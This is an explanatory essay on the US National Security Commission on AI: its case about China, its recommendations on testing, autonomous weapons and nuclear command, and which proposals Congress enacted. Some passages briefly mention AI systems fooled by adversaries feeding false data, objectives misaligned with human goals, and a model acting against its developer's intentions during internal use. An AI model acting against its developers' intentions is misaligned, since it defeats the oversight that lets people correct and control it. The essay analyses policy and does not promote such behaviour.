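NSCAI argued that China could take the lead in AI. It reported that China's total research spending had risen thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015 and would probably pass America's within ten years. According to a study it cited, Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 10 percent of AI papers in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025. Chinese universities were creating about 400 AI-related majors in 2019. Between 2011 and 2018, more than 90 percent of the Justice Department's cases alleging economic espionage for a state involved China.

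Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The thirtyfold rise covers all research, starts from a low base and ends two years before China published its AI plan. The espionage figure is China's share of the cases prosecutors brought, so it can't show how much AI knowledge China obtained or what difference it made.

The interim report also had a section on American strengths, and it is impressive:

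- American universities were still the leading centers of AI research.
- About 80 percent of foreigners who earned computer science doctorates in the United States, including those from China, stayed afterward.
- The country had more than 2,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as its nearest competitor.
- The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were home to about 90 percent of the industry that makes chipmaking equipment.

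The commissioners doubted a popular argument that China is superior in AI because its larger population supplies more data. They thought data on Chinese shoppers was useful mainly for understanding those shoppers.

*A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of NSCAI's final report, summarizes the evidence fairly. The United States was generally ahead in the leading indexes, but the gap was closing quickly, and China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it within a decade. The summary and letter at the front of the report, which busy people were more likely to read, are more alarming. They describe China as already an "AI peer in many areas" that "possesses the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States if trends do not change. These statements are consistent with the chapter but omit its estimate of the odds, even though China's ability to fulfill its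 publicly documented ambition was a forecast.

The commission also wrote that Chinese advances would not trouble it from a security standpoint if China were not a single-party authoritarian state that threatened American interests. It had solid evidence of repression in China, including the use of facial recognition against minorities. It reported that at least 74 other countries practiced AI surveillance too, many of them liberal democracies.

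The claim that the government was unprepared is the best-supported step in the commission's argument, probably because commissioners and staff had spent years working inside the agencies or trying to sell to them. The interim report describes a military AI application that takes two weeks to build. Its developers might then need more than six months to get permission to share the data, up to another year to get approval to run it on an existing network, and several more months for software updates. The Pentagon had more than 600 AI projects under way, but few had become established programs.

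Federal support for computer science had grown 12.7 percent in five years, while the number of tenure-track posts in the field had grown 118 percent. The National Science Foundation, which pays for most academic computer science, would have needed to double its budget for basic AI research just to fund the best proposals it received.

The evidence compares federal agencies with American companies, or with the needs of American universities. It does not establish that the United States was less prepared than China, where a ministry may also take eighteen months to approve a two-week project.

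American companies were already spending far more on AI than the government, so the commission had to explain why private spending was not enough. It argued that companies favor research they can sell, hire professors away from the universities that train the next generation, and have little reason to work on some military problems, such as protecting an AI system from an enemy who feeds it false data. This is a standard argument for public research and a good one. Schmidt and Work went further in their letter. They dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy," compared the sums they wanted with the cost of the interstate highways, and foresaw "hundreds of billions" in federal spending in the coming years.

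Much of the program would make sense even if China were not catching up. An agency that takes a year and a half to install useful software, for example, should fix that anyway. Other proposals, such as staying a set distance ahead of China in chips, depend heavily on the rivalry. So do the deadlines, since there would be little reason to insist on 2025 without a rival close behind.

### The main recommendations

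NSCAI's *The Final Report* has sixteen chapters. The table groups its main proposals by subject, based on the executive summary and chapter list.

| Subject | Main recommendations | Chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence adoption | Make the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025; build shared digital infrastructure; retire weapons unsuited to AI-enabled warfare; use AI at every stage of intelligence work | 2, 3, 5 |
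| Talent and immigration | Found a digital service academy and a civilian reserve corps; pass a second National Defense Education Act; ease visas and green cards for highly skilled workers | 6, 10 |
| White House organization | Create a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president; write a national technology strategy | 9 |
| Research money | Double non-defense AI research funding each year, to $32 billion by 2026; start a National Technology Foundation; give researchers shared computing and data | 11 |
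| Microelectronics | Stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips; subsidize chip factories in the United States | 13 |
| Technology protection | Control exports of chipmaking equipment jointly with allies; screen foreign investment more closely; guard university research | 14 |
| Alliances | Lead a coalition of democracies on emerging technology; set up an international AI research institute; reorganize the State Department | 15 |

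The remaining chapters cover foreign disinformation and cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, the testing of AI systems, civil liberties, patents, and related fields such as biotechnology.

Schmidt and Work called the shortage of skilled people the "single greatest inhibitor" to the government buying, building and using AI. They wanted to repeat an education law from the late 1950s that, according to NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* (2021), greatly increased the number of Americans with college degrees and paid for more math and science teachers. A new version would take years to produce engineers, so immigration had to fill the gap. Immigration was a significant part of the report, according to *AI Commission Immigrants Key to America's Tech Competitiveness* from CSET, Matheny's center at Georgetown.

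The commission's immigration proposals are in tension with its proposals on technology protection. It wanted to admit more foreign scientists but also to tighten visa checks to prevent harmful research ties. In principle, consular officers can do both by refusing a small number of applicants with links to China's military and welcoming the rest, but a Chinese graduate student may notice only that visas have become harder to get. The commissioners had warned in 2019 that imprecise investigations could make whole ethnic or national groups feel under suspicion.

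The 2025 target is vague because the commission, in its executive summary, told the Pentagon to set its own performance goals for readiness. This made the deadline more useful for creating urgency than for judging success.

### Draft laws and executive orders

Most of the sixteen chapters came with a "Blueprint for Action", a list of steps for named agencies and for Congress. NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* also lists a table of proposed funding and an appendix of draft legislative language. The fourth chapter, on autonomous weapons, is the only one without a blueprint listed there. Its main proposals were policy statements, international standards and talks with rivals. The commission's March 2020 recommendations already included draft legislation, and its October 2020 volume had about twenty pages of it.

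Draft text matters because a recommendation usually lacks the details a law needs. If a commission says the Pentagon should train its personnel staff to recognize AI skills, someone must still decide which official is responsible, which staff the rule covers, when the training starts and which existing statute to amend. Congressional aides have to settle such questions for hundreds of provisions in the few months when they write the defense bill. If the commission has already answered them, a sympathetic member can submit its text almost unchanged. The commission delivered its final report on March 1, just before the armed services committees began their spring drafting.

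Eleven days later, four of the commissioners testified at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees. Stefanik, whose bill had led to the commission, was the senior Republican on one of the subcommittees. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) said they had supplied draft laws and executive orders to help the president and Congress "move rapidly". Congress had already adopted a number of the 2020 proposals in the previous year's defense bill.

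Supplying draft legislative text gives a commission more influence than its advisory status suggests, because whoever writes the first draft settles many details that nobody later reopens. The closed meetings and unpublished shareholdings of the commission's early period matter partly for this reason. Draft text also makes a commission easier to check, because anyone can compare its wording with the law Congress passed.

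Even if a policy used the commission's wording, that would not prove the commission caused it. According to a 2021 article in Defense One, many of the recommendations fitted what the Biden administration already wanted on supply chains, talent and China. The commission's warning about dependence on foreign chips echoed a recent executive order.

### Competition and cooperation in Chapter 9

In Chapter 9, NSCAI said that to win the competition with China, the White House had to take charge of technology policy and the country had to settle the terms on which it would keep cooperating with its competitors. The commissioners did not want to cut the United States off from China.

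The case for continued cooperation was mostly practical. American and Chinese researchers, investors and companies depended on one another, and the commissioners, crediting an essay by Schmidt, thought these ties were often good for both sides. Industry and university leaders had warned them in 2019 that if the ties were cut, American laboratories would lose talent and American firms would lose customers, and that blocking sales could push China to develop its own technology sooner. The commission therefore recommended "targeted disentanglement", separating the two countries in a few sectors critical to security while leaving most research and trade alone. It did not explain in that chapter how to tell when a sector was critical enough, which is hard to judge for a technology with so many uses.

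The chapter also proposed a regular, high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. The two governments would use it to find joint projects on global problems, such as climate change and natural disasters, and to raise concerns about particular uses of AI and other technologies.

The commission proposed much stronger institutions for competition than for cooperation with China. It recommended a council of cabinet secretaries led by the vice president, a new assistant to the president to run the council day to day, and a national strategy aimed at long-term American leadership. Its proposal for cooperation was a recurring meeting, at which American officials would also press Beijing to follow international norms.

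In its interim report, the commission had considered talks with China and Russia on "AI safety" as an area where rivals might share an interest. The aims it set for the dialogue in Chapter 9 do not mention safety, although the second is broad enough to include it. Its more specific proposals for talks with rivals about dangerous uses of AI, in Chapter 4, concern nuclear weapons and the risk that military AI could escalate a crisis.

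## What the AI commission said about safety and autonomous weapons

The AI commission dealt with safety mainly in two chapters of its 2021 final report. Chapter 7 covers how an agency can tell whether an AI system will work, and Chapter 4 covers autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human action. Both chapters concern systems the government buys and uses. The commissioners said much less about general-purpose models built by private companies, which later became a main subject of AI safety policy.

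### Justified confidence

Chapter 7 of NSCAI's report, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, takes the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard. According to the standard, people need grounds for confidence in a system before they depend on it, and the more they depend on it, the stronger those grounds must be. The commissioners cared about this because if AI systems often fail, or fail unpredictably with serious results, officials will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them.

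By this argument, safety helps the country compete, so the commission did not have to choose between the two. But the argument holds only if people refuse systems they have grounds to distrust, and an official under pressure to keep up with China might accept one anyway. NSCAI itself had written in its January 2021 draft that "whoever translates AI developments into applications first will have the advantage", which is a reason to hurry testing.

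The chapter's recommendations start with reliability. The commissioners wrote that current systems are often brittle at the limits of what they can do, and that those limits are hard to locate in advance. Suppose engineers train software on summer photographs of missile launchers, and it finds 98 out of 100 in tests. In snow it might find only half, or mistake farm trucks for launchers, and the engineers may have had no way to predict this. An enemy could also deliberately fool it. The commission asked for more federal research on making AI secure and robust, and on interpretability, which would help users understand whether a system is working as intended. It also wanted designers to assume that parts of a system will fail and to limit the damage, for example by having each component check the data it receives and passes on.

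People add to the problem by trusting machines too much in some situations and too little in others. An operator who has watched an accurate system for months may stop checking it. The commission wanted national-security laboratories to run a sustained research program on human-machine teaming. Researchers would study how well people and AI perform together, how much information an operator can absorb, and when one should hand control to the other.

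The largest technical task was TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking that engineers built a system to its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The commissioners thought that the military could not get enough assurance about AI from its existing methods and that agencies had no common measures of trustworthiness. They called for "an entirely new type of TEVV", with continuous testing and test ranges that combine real equipment with simulations. Continuous testing matters because developers keep changing AI software, so a good result in March is weak evidence about the version in use in June. The commission also wanted the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to supply metrics and tools and keep them current.

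The commission reported that only the Defense Department had a dedicated official for responsible AI, and that employees at other national-security agencies did this work voluntarily and part-time. It recommended a full-time senior official in each national-security agency and armed service, along with audits, a review process for the riskiest systems, channels for employees to raise concerns, and appeals for people harmed by an AI system.

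Much of this came from an earlier NSCAI document, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, which recommends practices for agencies. The commission first published it in July 2020 and included an updated version as an appendix to the final report. One practice is to document an AI system throughout its life, recording the data used to train and test it, the test methods, and when a change of use requires retesting. Outsiders could criticize the practices before the final report came out. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), a review the Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote for the commission, drew on a workshop the institute held in September 2020.

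The vocabulary of Chapter 7 remained in use. In September 2022, a board on Army research held the three-day workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). Katharina McFarland had chaired the board while she was a commissioner. A separate National Academies study, on how the Air Force should test AI under operational conditions, quoted the commission's passage on testing. It also reported that the Air Force's adoption of AI had so far been slow and limited, so there is little experience from which to judge whether better testing speeds adoption, as the commission's argument implies.

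### Alignment and general-purpose models

Word counts give a rough but fair idea of the commissioners' interests. The official web summary of Chapter 7 does not contain "safety", "alignment", "AGI", "general intelligence" or "loss of control". The full text of Chapter 4 uses "safety" twice, not counting a pull quote, once in a call for countries to encourage safety and respect for the law of war and once in an endnote about unofficial talks with Chinese experts. It uses "loss of control" once, in a passage about keeping weapons from unauthorized users, and does not use "alignment" or "AGI".

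The commission asked for more federal money for research on robustness and interpretability, both of which safety researchers were already working on in 2021. In a short passage of the NSCAI report's introductory chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", the commissioners also acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment. This was probably one of the earliest such calls from an official American body, and it went further than the 2019 interim report, which had set AGI aside. But the research recommendations in the summary of Chapter 7 do not repeat it.

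The commissioners also cited the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that used the technology behind today's chatbots, and wrote that few people would have predicted such systems five years earlier. They treated GPT-3 as a sign of how hard AI is to forecast. The introductory chapter then moves on to new uses of AI, such as translation and disaster response.

In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley sent the commission a joint letter, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*, urging it to give safety more weight. They agreed that the United States should try to keep its lead, but warned against letting the pursuit of advantage "drive reckless innovation". Their main request to the Pentagon was for incentives that put safety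 ahead of expediency, such as rewards for people who find faults and consequences for those who undermine trustworthy use. They also wanted safety standards in military purchasing and more federal money for safety research.

The three groups also warned in their letter that AI in power grids or nuclear command systems could fail through "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals", and they asked government forecasters to pay particular attention to AGI. The commissioners had therefore heard the argument before they finished their report. They adopted some of what the groups supported, including a standing panel of experts to advise agencies on responsible AI, which the commission had first proposed in March 2020. The summary of Chapter 7 includes many oversight measures but no rule that safety comes before speed.

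A fielded weapon and a general-purpose model need different kinds of safety work. A weapon has a stated purpose, a known buyer and a chain of command. Testers can specify the targets it should recognize and the places where it will operate, and a commander can withdraw it. A general-purpose model may write software and answer medical questions for users its developer has never met, so testers can't work from a full list of its uses. Some of the danger also comes before release, for instance if someone steals the model or if it acts against its developer's intentions while the company is using it internally.

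Most of Chapter 7 would help with the weapon. Research on robustness and interpretability could help with both, as could NIST's standards. But the commission's oversight proposals applied to government agencies, so they would have placed no new duties on a company that never sold a model to an agency.

Early readers interested in safety had mixed reactions. Jeffrey Ding, one of the commission's outside contributors, wrote in his newsletter that readers should get past "the bluster in the beginning", which he saw as marketing for a Washington audience. He thought the report had some smart, moderate ideas and gave Chapter 7 as an example. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, discussed the report in April 2021 on a short Recode Daily podcast, *Is AI really a national security threat?*, subtitled "Why we shouldn't treat AI development as an arms race." Ding's praise was for the advice on testing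 and the podcast's criticism was of the whole report's premise, so they could both be right. The report attracted little comment on web forums about extreme risks from AI, although some AI policy specialists were already sharing it.

### The case against banning autonomous weapons

The United States has used weapons with autonomous functions for decades. One example in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations to discuss whether newer systems need new rules. NSCAI gave its position in that debate in Chapter 4 of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. Defense One (2021) expected the chapter to be the most controversial part of the report.

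The commissioners held that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war if a human authorized their use. They thought the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure this, and saw little evidence that America's rivals had equally rigorous ones. They did not support a global ban.

The commission began its legal argument with the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. It cited a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets led to about half of the incidents in which American forces killed or injured civilians. Software that recognized targets more accurately could therefore save many lives. The study is good evidence of the size of the problem, but it does not show that AI would make fewer mistakes in combat.

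The law also requires an attacker to weigh the expected military gain against harm to civilians. The commission left that judgment to a human commander, who would be accountable for the result. But once a person had authorized an attack on "a target or group of targets", the weapon could carry out the remaining steps alone. A weapon that stayed in a city for a long time might need fresh authorization more often than one operating underwater, where there are few civilians and conditions change less. The commissioners rejected a rule requiring human approval for every step, because commanders might respond by using cruder, unguided weapons.

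A critique on the legal site Just Security identified the weak point in this account, which is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target. The commission had warned that system failures, unexpected interactions and the speed of combat could escalate a conflict. The critique argued that these factors also make a weapon's effects on nearby civilians unpredictable, and that the commission could have explored this danger in more depth. More frequent authorization in cities partly addresses the problem, but a commander who approves an attack on a group of vehicles may still not know which one the weapon will hit, or whether someone has since parked a school bus among them.

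The commission opposed a treaty partly because governments had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, so a ban might be too vague or might cover existing American systems. Agreeing on a definition is diplomatically difficult but not impossible, since the Pentagon had defined autonomous weapons for its own purposes in 2012.

A stronger objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. A drone that needs a human's permission to fire may differ from one that does not only in its software. Inspectors would have to examine that software at short notice, and no military is likely to show a rival its weapons' code.

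The commissioners also expected that Russia and China would not keep their promises, and that a treaty would therefore mainly restrain countries that obey international law. They gave no evidence for this prediction in their case against a treaty. Earlier in the chapter, they had argued that the two countries were unlikely to follow the same ethical and legal standards as the United States, citing the poor performance of robotic ground vehicles that Russia had sent to Syria and China's export of armed drones, including one whose maker advertised autonomous strikes. An advertisement is weak evidence of what a drone can do, and neither example shows whether either government would keep a treaty it had signed. The commission also feared that a ban would divide the United States from its allies, although it noted that no country with an American defense treaty had yet supported a ban.

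Arms-control advocates rejected both the commission's legal argument and its general outlook. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, contrasted the commission's confidence with the common view among human-rights and arms-control groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to follow the law of war. He was writing about the January draft and saw "a distinct Cold War character" in it. Garcia (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Wars*, argued that the commission had repeated "an outdated story line" and missed a chance to set out an American-led plan for using AI for the common good.

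The commission wrote that governments might one day regulate particular kinds of autonomous weapons if they could verify compliance, and it asked the Defense and Energy departments to work on ways to verify it. One idea was for a weapon to keep authenticated records of its operation, which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. This is a reasonable response to the verification problem, but until someone solved that problem, the commission's position allowed every country to keep building autonomous weapons.

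The commissioners also warned that competition could make weapons less safe, because states might feel pressure to field untested systems and to favor designs that react too quickly for effective human oversight. They put this warning in their discussion of Russia and China, but the same pressure would affect the American military, which the commission was urging to be ready for AI by 2025. The Pentagon's procedures would protect against that pressure only if officials followed them even when rushed.

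### Nuclear decisions and talks with rivals

The commission was far more willing to seek restraint on nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to publicly affirm its existing policy that only humans could authorize their use, to repeat this in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, and to press Russia and China for similar commitments. The commissioners were less sure of Russia and China. They cited reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and noted that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say China would make such a pledge.

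No one could verify a nuclear pledge either, but the commissioners thought it could still be stabilizing. They argued that a country would have less incentive to automate launch decisions if it was confident that its rivals were not doing so. They described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But in a prisoner's dilemma that confidence would not help, because each country would still do better by automating. Their argument fits an assurance game better, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other.

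Differences in what a country could gain by cheating help to explain why the commission supported a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches but opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, though neither could be verified. An army might gain a good deal by secretly keeping autonomous weapons that its enemy had given up. It is harder to see what a country would gain by being the only one whose computers can start a nuclear war. The commissioners acknowledged one possible reason in an endnote, which is that leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order. A pledge would probably not change such a leader's mind.

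They also wanted the United States to discuss AI and crisis stability in its existing security dialogue with Russia, and to start an equivalent dialogue with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade. Each side would explain how it expected to use autonomous systems and where it thought a conventional conflict might escalate. Later talks could produce an agreement on "rules of the road" for autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The parties might also build automated "tripwires" into these systems to stop them from escalating a conflict without human approval.

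The commissioners credited the incidents agreement to a 2021 report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Scharre, another of the commission's outside contributors, put the chapter's proposals to a panel that CNAS (2021) held the week the final report came out. Arms-control experts also met commission representatives in November 2020 and called for human control of nuclear decisions, tripwires, and talks with Russia and China. According to Klare, the commission adopted all of these proposals in some form. These critics did not win a ban, but they supplied or reinforced much of the chapter's advice on nuclear risk.

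### What happened to the proposals

The commission's nuclear recommendation was the most successful. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge that year.

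The American commitment was broader than the commission's request, which covered only the authorization to use nuclear weapons. The difference matters because the commissioners favored using AI for early warning and for combining data from several sensors. A president might have only minutes to decide. If software has assembled all the evidence of an attack, a human may make the formal decision but have little chance to question that evidence.

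China's position also changed. On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission had sought such a commitment from China three and a half years earlier. It cannot take all the credit, since arms-control experts had urged the same thing and American diplomats had already made the pledge with allies. But the statement is evidence that a competition-first framing does not rule out safety agreements with a rival. The agreement was narrow, provided no means of inspection, and did not include Russia.

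The wider talks made less progress. The United States suspended its strategic dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but this fell well short of the regular dialogue among military, diplomatic and security officials that the commission wanted. Work on shared standards went better. In February 2023 the State Department launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries later endorsed.

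The commission based much of its confidence in American procedures on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2012 version required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, it kept the human-judgment standard and the senior reviews and added its ethical principles for AI. Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, led the office responsible for the revision.

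The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike, which is close to what the commission recommended. But it is a department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need.

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed an earlier check, before the government awards a contract. The military would have to certify an AI system and document it in a standardized "model card" listing the assessments performed, the training data, the known ways the system fails and its suitable uses. The proposal builds on the kind of documentation the commission recommended, and would also give Congress a basis for judging where a system can be trusted. The group argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack are design problems,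 which an operator can do little about once a weapon is in the field. This is a serious difficulty for Chapter 4, which relies heavily on an accountable commander, because a commander can be answerable for a strike without having had any way to discover the fault that caused it.

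## Which recommendations became law

Proposals from the AI commission became federal law mainly through the defense bills for fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first passed two months before the commission's final report, so it drew on recommendations the commission had issued in 2020.

President Trump vetoed that act in December 2020 because of disputes unrelated to AI, including one over the legal protections of social media companies. It became law on January 1, 2021, when the Senate completed the override by 81 votes to 13 (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2021). Few AI measures could have survived a veto by themselves. The bill also included proposals from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created in the same 2018 act as the AI commission to study how to defend the country against cyberattacks.

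### The three defense bills

*Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), an explainer from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 20 provisions, seven of which concern the Pentagon. Congress gave the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center an outside board of advisers and ordered the department to find at least five management tasks that existing AI systems could improve. It also gave the defense secretary 180 days to review how the department used its direct-hiring powers for AI specialists. The commission had complained in 2019 that agencies were neglecting such powers.

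Most of the other provisions belong to the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress included in the defense bill to coordinate AI research across civilian, military and intelligence agencies. The act created a National AI Initiative Office in the White House. It also gave a committee of agencies two years to write a strategic plan for AI research, including research on safety and security, and set up an outside advisory committee with a subcommittee on police use of AI. The White House launched the new office on January 12, 2021, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021).

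The fiscal 2022 act, which President Biden signed on December 27, 2021, was the first defense bill after the final report, and its AI provisions were modest. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* lists mostly plans, reviews and pilot programs. The act required the Pentagon to set objectives for its use of AI, plan the shared digital infrastructure needed to build and test it, and make it easier for its units to contract with leading AI companies. A CNAS analyst called the act "a solid first step" but wanted stronger measures to recruit talent and more investment in research infrastructure.

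Congress also required the defense secretary to report annually for two years on every commission recommendation that concerned the Defense Department, according to *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. For each recommendation the secretary intended to carry out, the report had to give a timeline and list any extra resources or powers the department needed. The secretary had to justify rejecting any of the others. Annual briefings had to cover the money spent. The requirement was sensible because officials can ignore an advisory report more easily than they can defend a written refusal. But Congress did not require the department to publish its responses, and it set no penalty for rejecting a recommendation.

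The fiscal 2023 act reached further into civilian agencies. It required the White House budget office to consider the commission's April 2021 recommendations when advising agencies on their use of AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* (2022). These recommendations came from an updated version of *Key Considerations*, the commission's guide to responsible practice.

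The table pairs some of the commission's proposals with the closest provision in the three acts.

| Proposal | Provision | What Congress required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the head of the Joint AI Center report to the defense secretary | Fiscal 2021, section 232 | The head reports to the deputy secretary | The Pentagon closed the center in June 2022 and gave its work to a new office |
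| Set up a committee of senior defense officials on emerging technology | Fiscal 2021, section 236 | Nothing; the secretary may set one up | The authority expired in October 2024 |
| Create a technology council in the White House | Fiscal 2021, section 5102 | A smaller office to coordinate AI policy | The office opened in January 2021; none of the three acts created the council |
| Try out a shared national computing resource | Fiscal 2021, section 5106 | A task force to plan one | The task force delivered its plan in January 2023 |
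| Have NIST supply measures and tools for trustworthy AI | Fiscal 2021, section 5301 | A risk-management framework within two years | NIST published it in January 2023 |
| Set performance goals for military use of AI | Fiscal 2022, section 226 | Objectives within 180 days, and metrics to track them | Congress left the choice of targets to the Pentagon |
| Teach senior leaders about emerging technology | Fiscal 2022, section 228 | A program within two years, compulsory for senior officers and executives within five | The five-year deadline falls on December 27, 2026 |
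| Use AI at every stage of intelligence work | Fiscal 2023, section 6721 | Reports on adoption, and audits by inspectors general | The audits fell due in December 2024 |
| Spread the commission's responsible-AI practices | Fiscal 2023, section 7224 | The budget office must consider them | The office issued guidance in March 2024 and replaced it in April 2025 |
| Found a Digital Service Academy | None | Nothing | None of the three acts created it |

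Several of these provisions match the recommendations only loosely. One recommendation was for the Joint AI Center's director to report to the defense secretary instead of the chief information officer, but Congress had the director report to the deputy secretary. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office later replaced the center, and its head also reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the office under its research and engineering chief.

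A match between a recommendation and a law does not show that the commission caused the provision. Stanford HAI writes that it had "a leading role" in shaping the legislation on a shared computing resource, which the commission had also recommended. Both may have contributed, but a tally of the commission's successes would credit the provision to the commission alone.

### The NIST risk-management framework

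The order to NIST is the best example of a proposal that was carried out. Congress gave the agency two years to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems. It had to provide standards for assessing whether a system is trustworthy and common definitions of terms such as transparency, safety and privacy. NIST published the first version on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks late.

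The framework divides the work into four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants software to decide which X-rays a doctor should see first would govern the risk by setting rules for staff and naming someone with the power to stop the project. It would map the risk by working out what the software is for, who will use it and which patients an error would hurt. To measure the risk, it might run the software on a few thousand of its old scans and compare error rates for different groups of patients. To manage what it finds, it might have a doctor recheck some of the scans marked low priority, or decide not to buy the software.

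Companies don't have to follow the NIST framework, because NIST writes standards but cannot enforce them. Still, the framework covers private companies' systems, which most of the commission's safety proposals did not. It came out two months after ChatGPT, and in July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI, covering dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but did not tell the agency to withdraw it.

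The commission deserves only part of the credit. Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced the National AI Initiative Act as a separate bill in March 2020, the month the commission published its first recommendations. When the commission asked NIST in its final report to supply metrics and tools, the order to NIST was already law.

The framework is also reasonable evidence that presenting AI policy primarily as competition can help a safety measure. One purpose of the National AI Initiative was to ensure that the United States led the world in "trustworthy" AI, so members of Congress could vote for risk standards as a way to maintain the country's lead. The act also passed as part of a defense bill that had enough votes to override a veto. As a bipartisan research bill that placed no duties on companies, it might eventually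 have passed on its own, but it would have had to wait for time on the legislative calendar.

### The steering committee and the Digital Service Academy

The recommendation for a steering committee on emerging technology became law with very little change to its wording. The committee would have brought together the deputy defense secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, four under secretaries and the chief information officer. They were to write a strategy for keeping the military's technological lead and recommend how to carry it out.

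Section 236 only permitted the defense secretary to set up the steering committee. The secretary hardly needed an act of Congress to convene a group of deputies, and could let the authority lapse without explaining why. The commission's final report, which came out after the act passed, still proposed a steering committee, according to GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*. Stanford HAI's summaries of the next two acts list nothing that turned the permission into an order. A count of recommendations that became law would still include the committee, even though section 236 did not require it.

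The proposed Digital Service Academy did worse. Federal News Network reported that the commission had modeled the university on the five military service academies. Students would get a subsidized education and then owe the government several years of civilian work. The commission kept pressing for it after the final report. GovCIO Media's *AI Commission Pushes for Digital Workforce Reform* describes it as one of the commission's two main proposals for the federal digital workforce, along with a reserve corps. Both came up at a Brookings Institution event covered in The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*, where Senator Ernst, who had sponsored the Senate bill to create the commission, urged support for what the commission had "laid out for us".

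Congress was willing to support AI teaching at a government college. In the fiscal 2022 act it formally established the United States Naval Community College, whose subjects include AI, data science and software engineering. That college serves the Navy and Marine Corps, so it fell under the armed services committees' jurisdiction and had a department to run it. The proposed academy would have needed a campus, a faculty, accreditation and a budget for years before it produced a graduate. Its graduates would have worked across the government, so no single department had much reason to push for it. This is an inference from the designs of the two proposals, but these differences seem a more likely reason the academy was not created than opposition to the idea.

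The executive branch created a cheaper substitute for the academy without a new law. In August 2021 the General Services Administration, which handles property and technology for other agencies, started the U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for people early in technology careers. The fellowship did less than the academy would have done, because it recruits people who already have the skills instead of training new ones.

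### Which proposals passed most easily

The easiest proposals to pass were instructions to the Pentagon that cost little, such as a new reporting line, a review due in 180 days or a plan for something larger. The armed services committees could approve these on their own, and their leaders had picked four of the commissioners. Proposals that made it easier for the military to buy commercial AI also tended to pass. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), a Wired article, cites an order to use an existing exchange program to bring in more AI talent from technology companies. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who had helped organize the protests at Google over drone footage, told Wired that the commission was "writing policy and legislation from the sidelines" that could bring big technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

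Proposals that needed a new institution, or other committees' approval, did badly. None of Stanford HAI's three summaries mentions easier green cards for AI specialists, a cabinet-level technology council or a National Technology Foundation.

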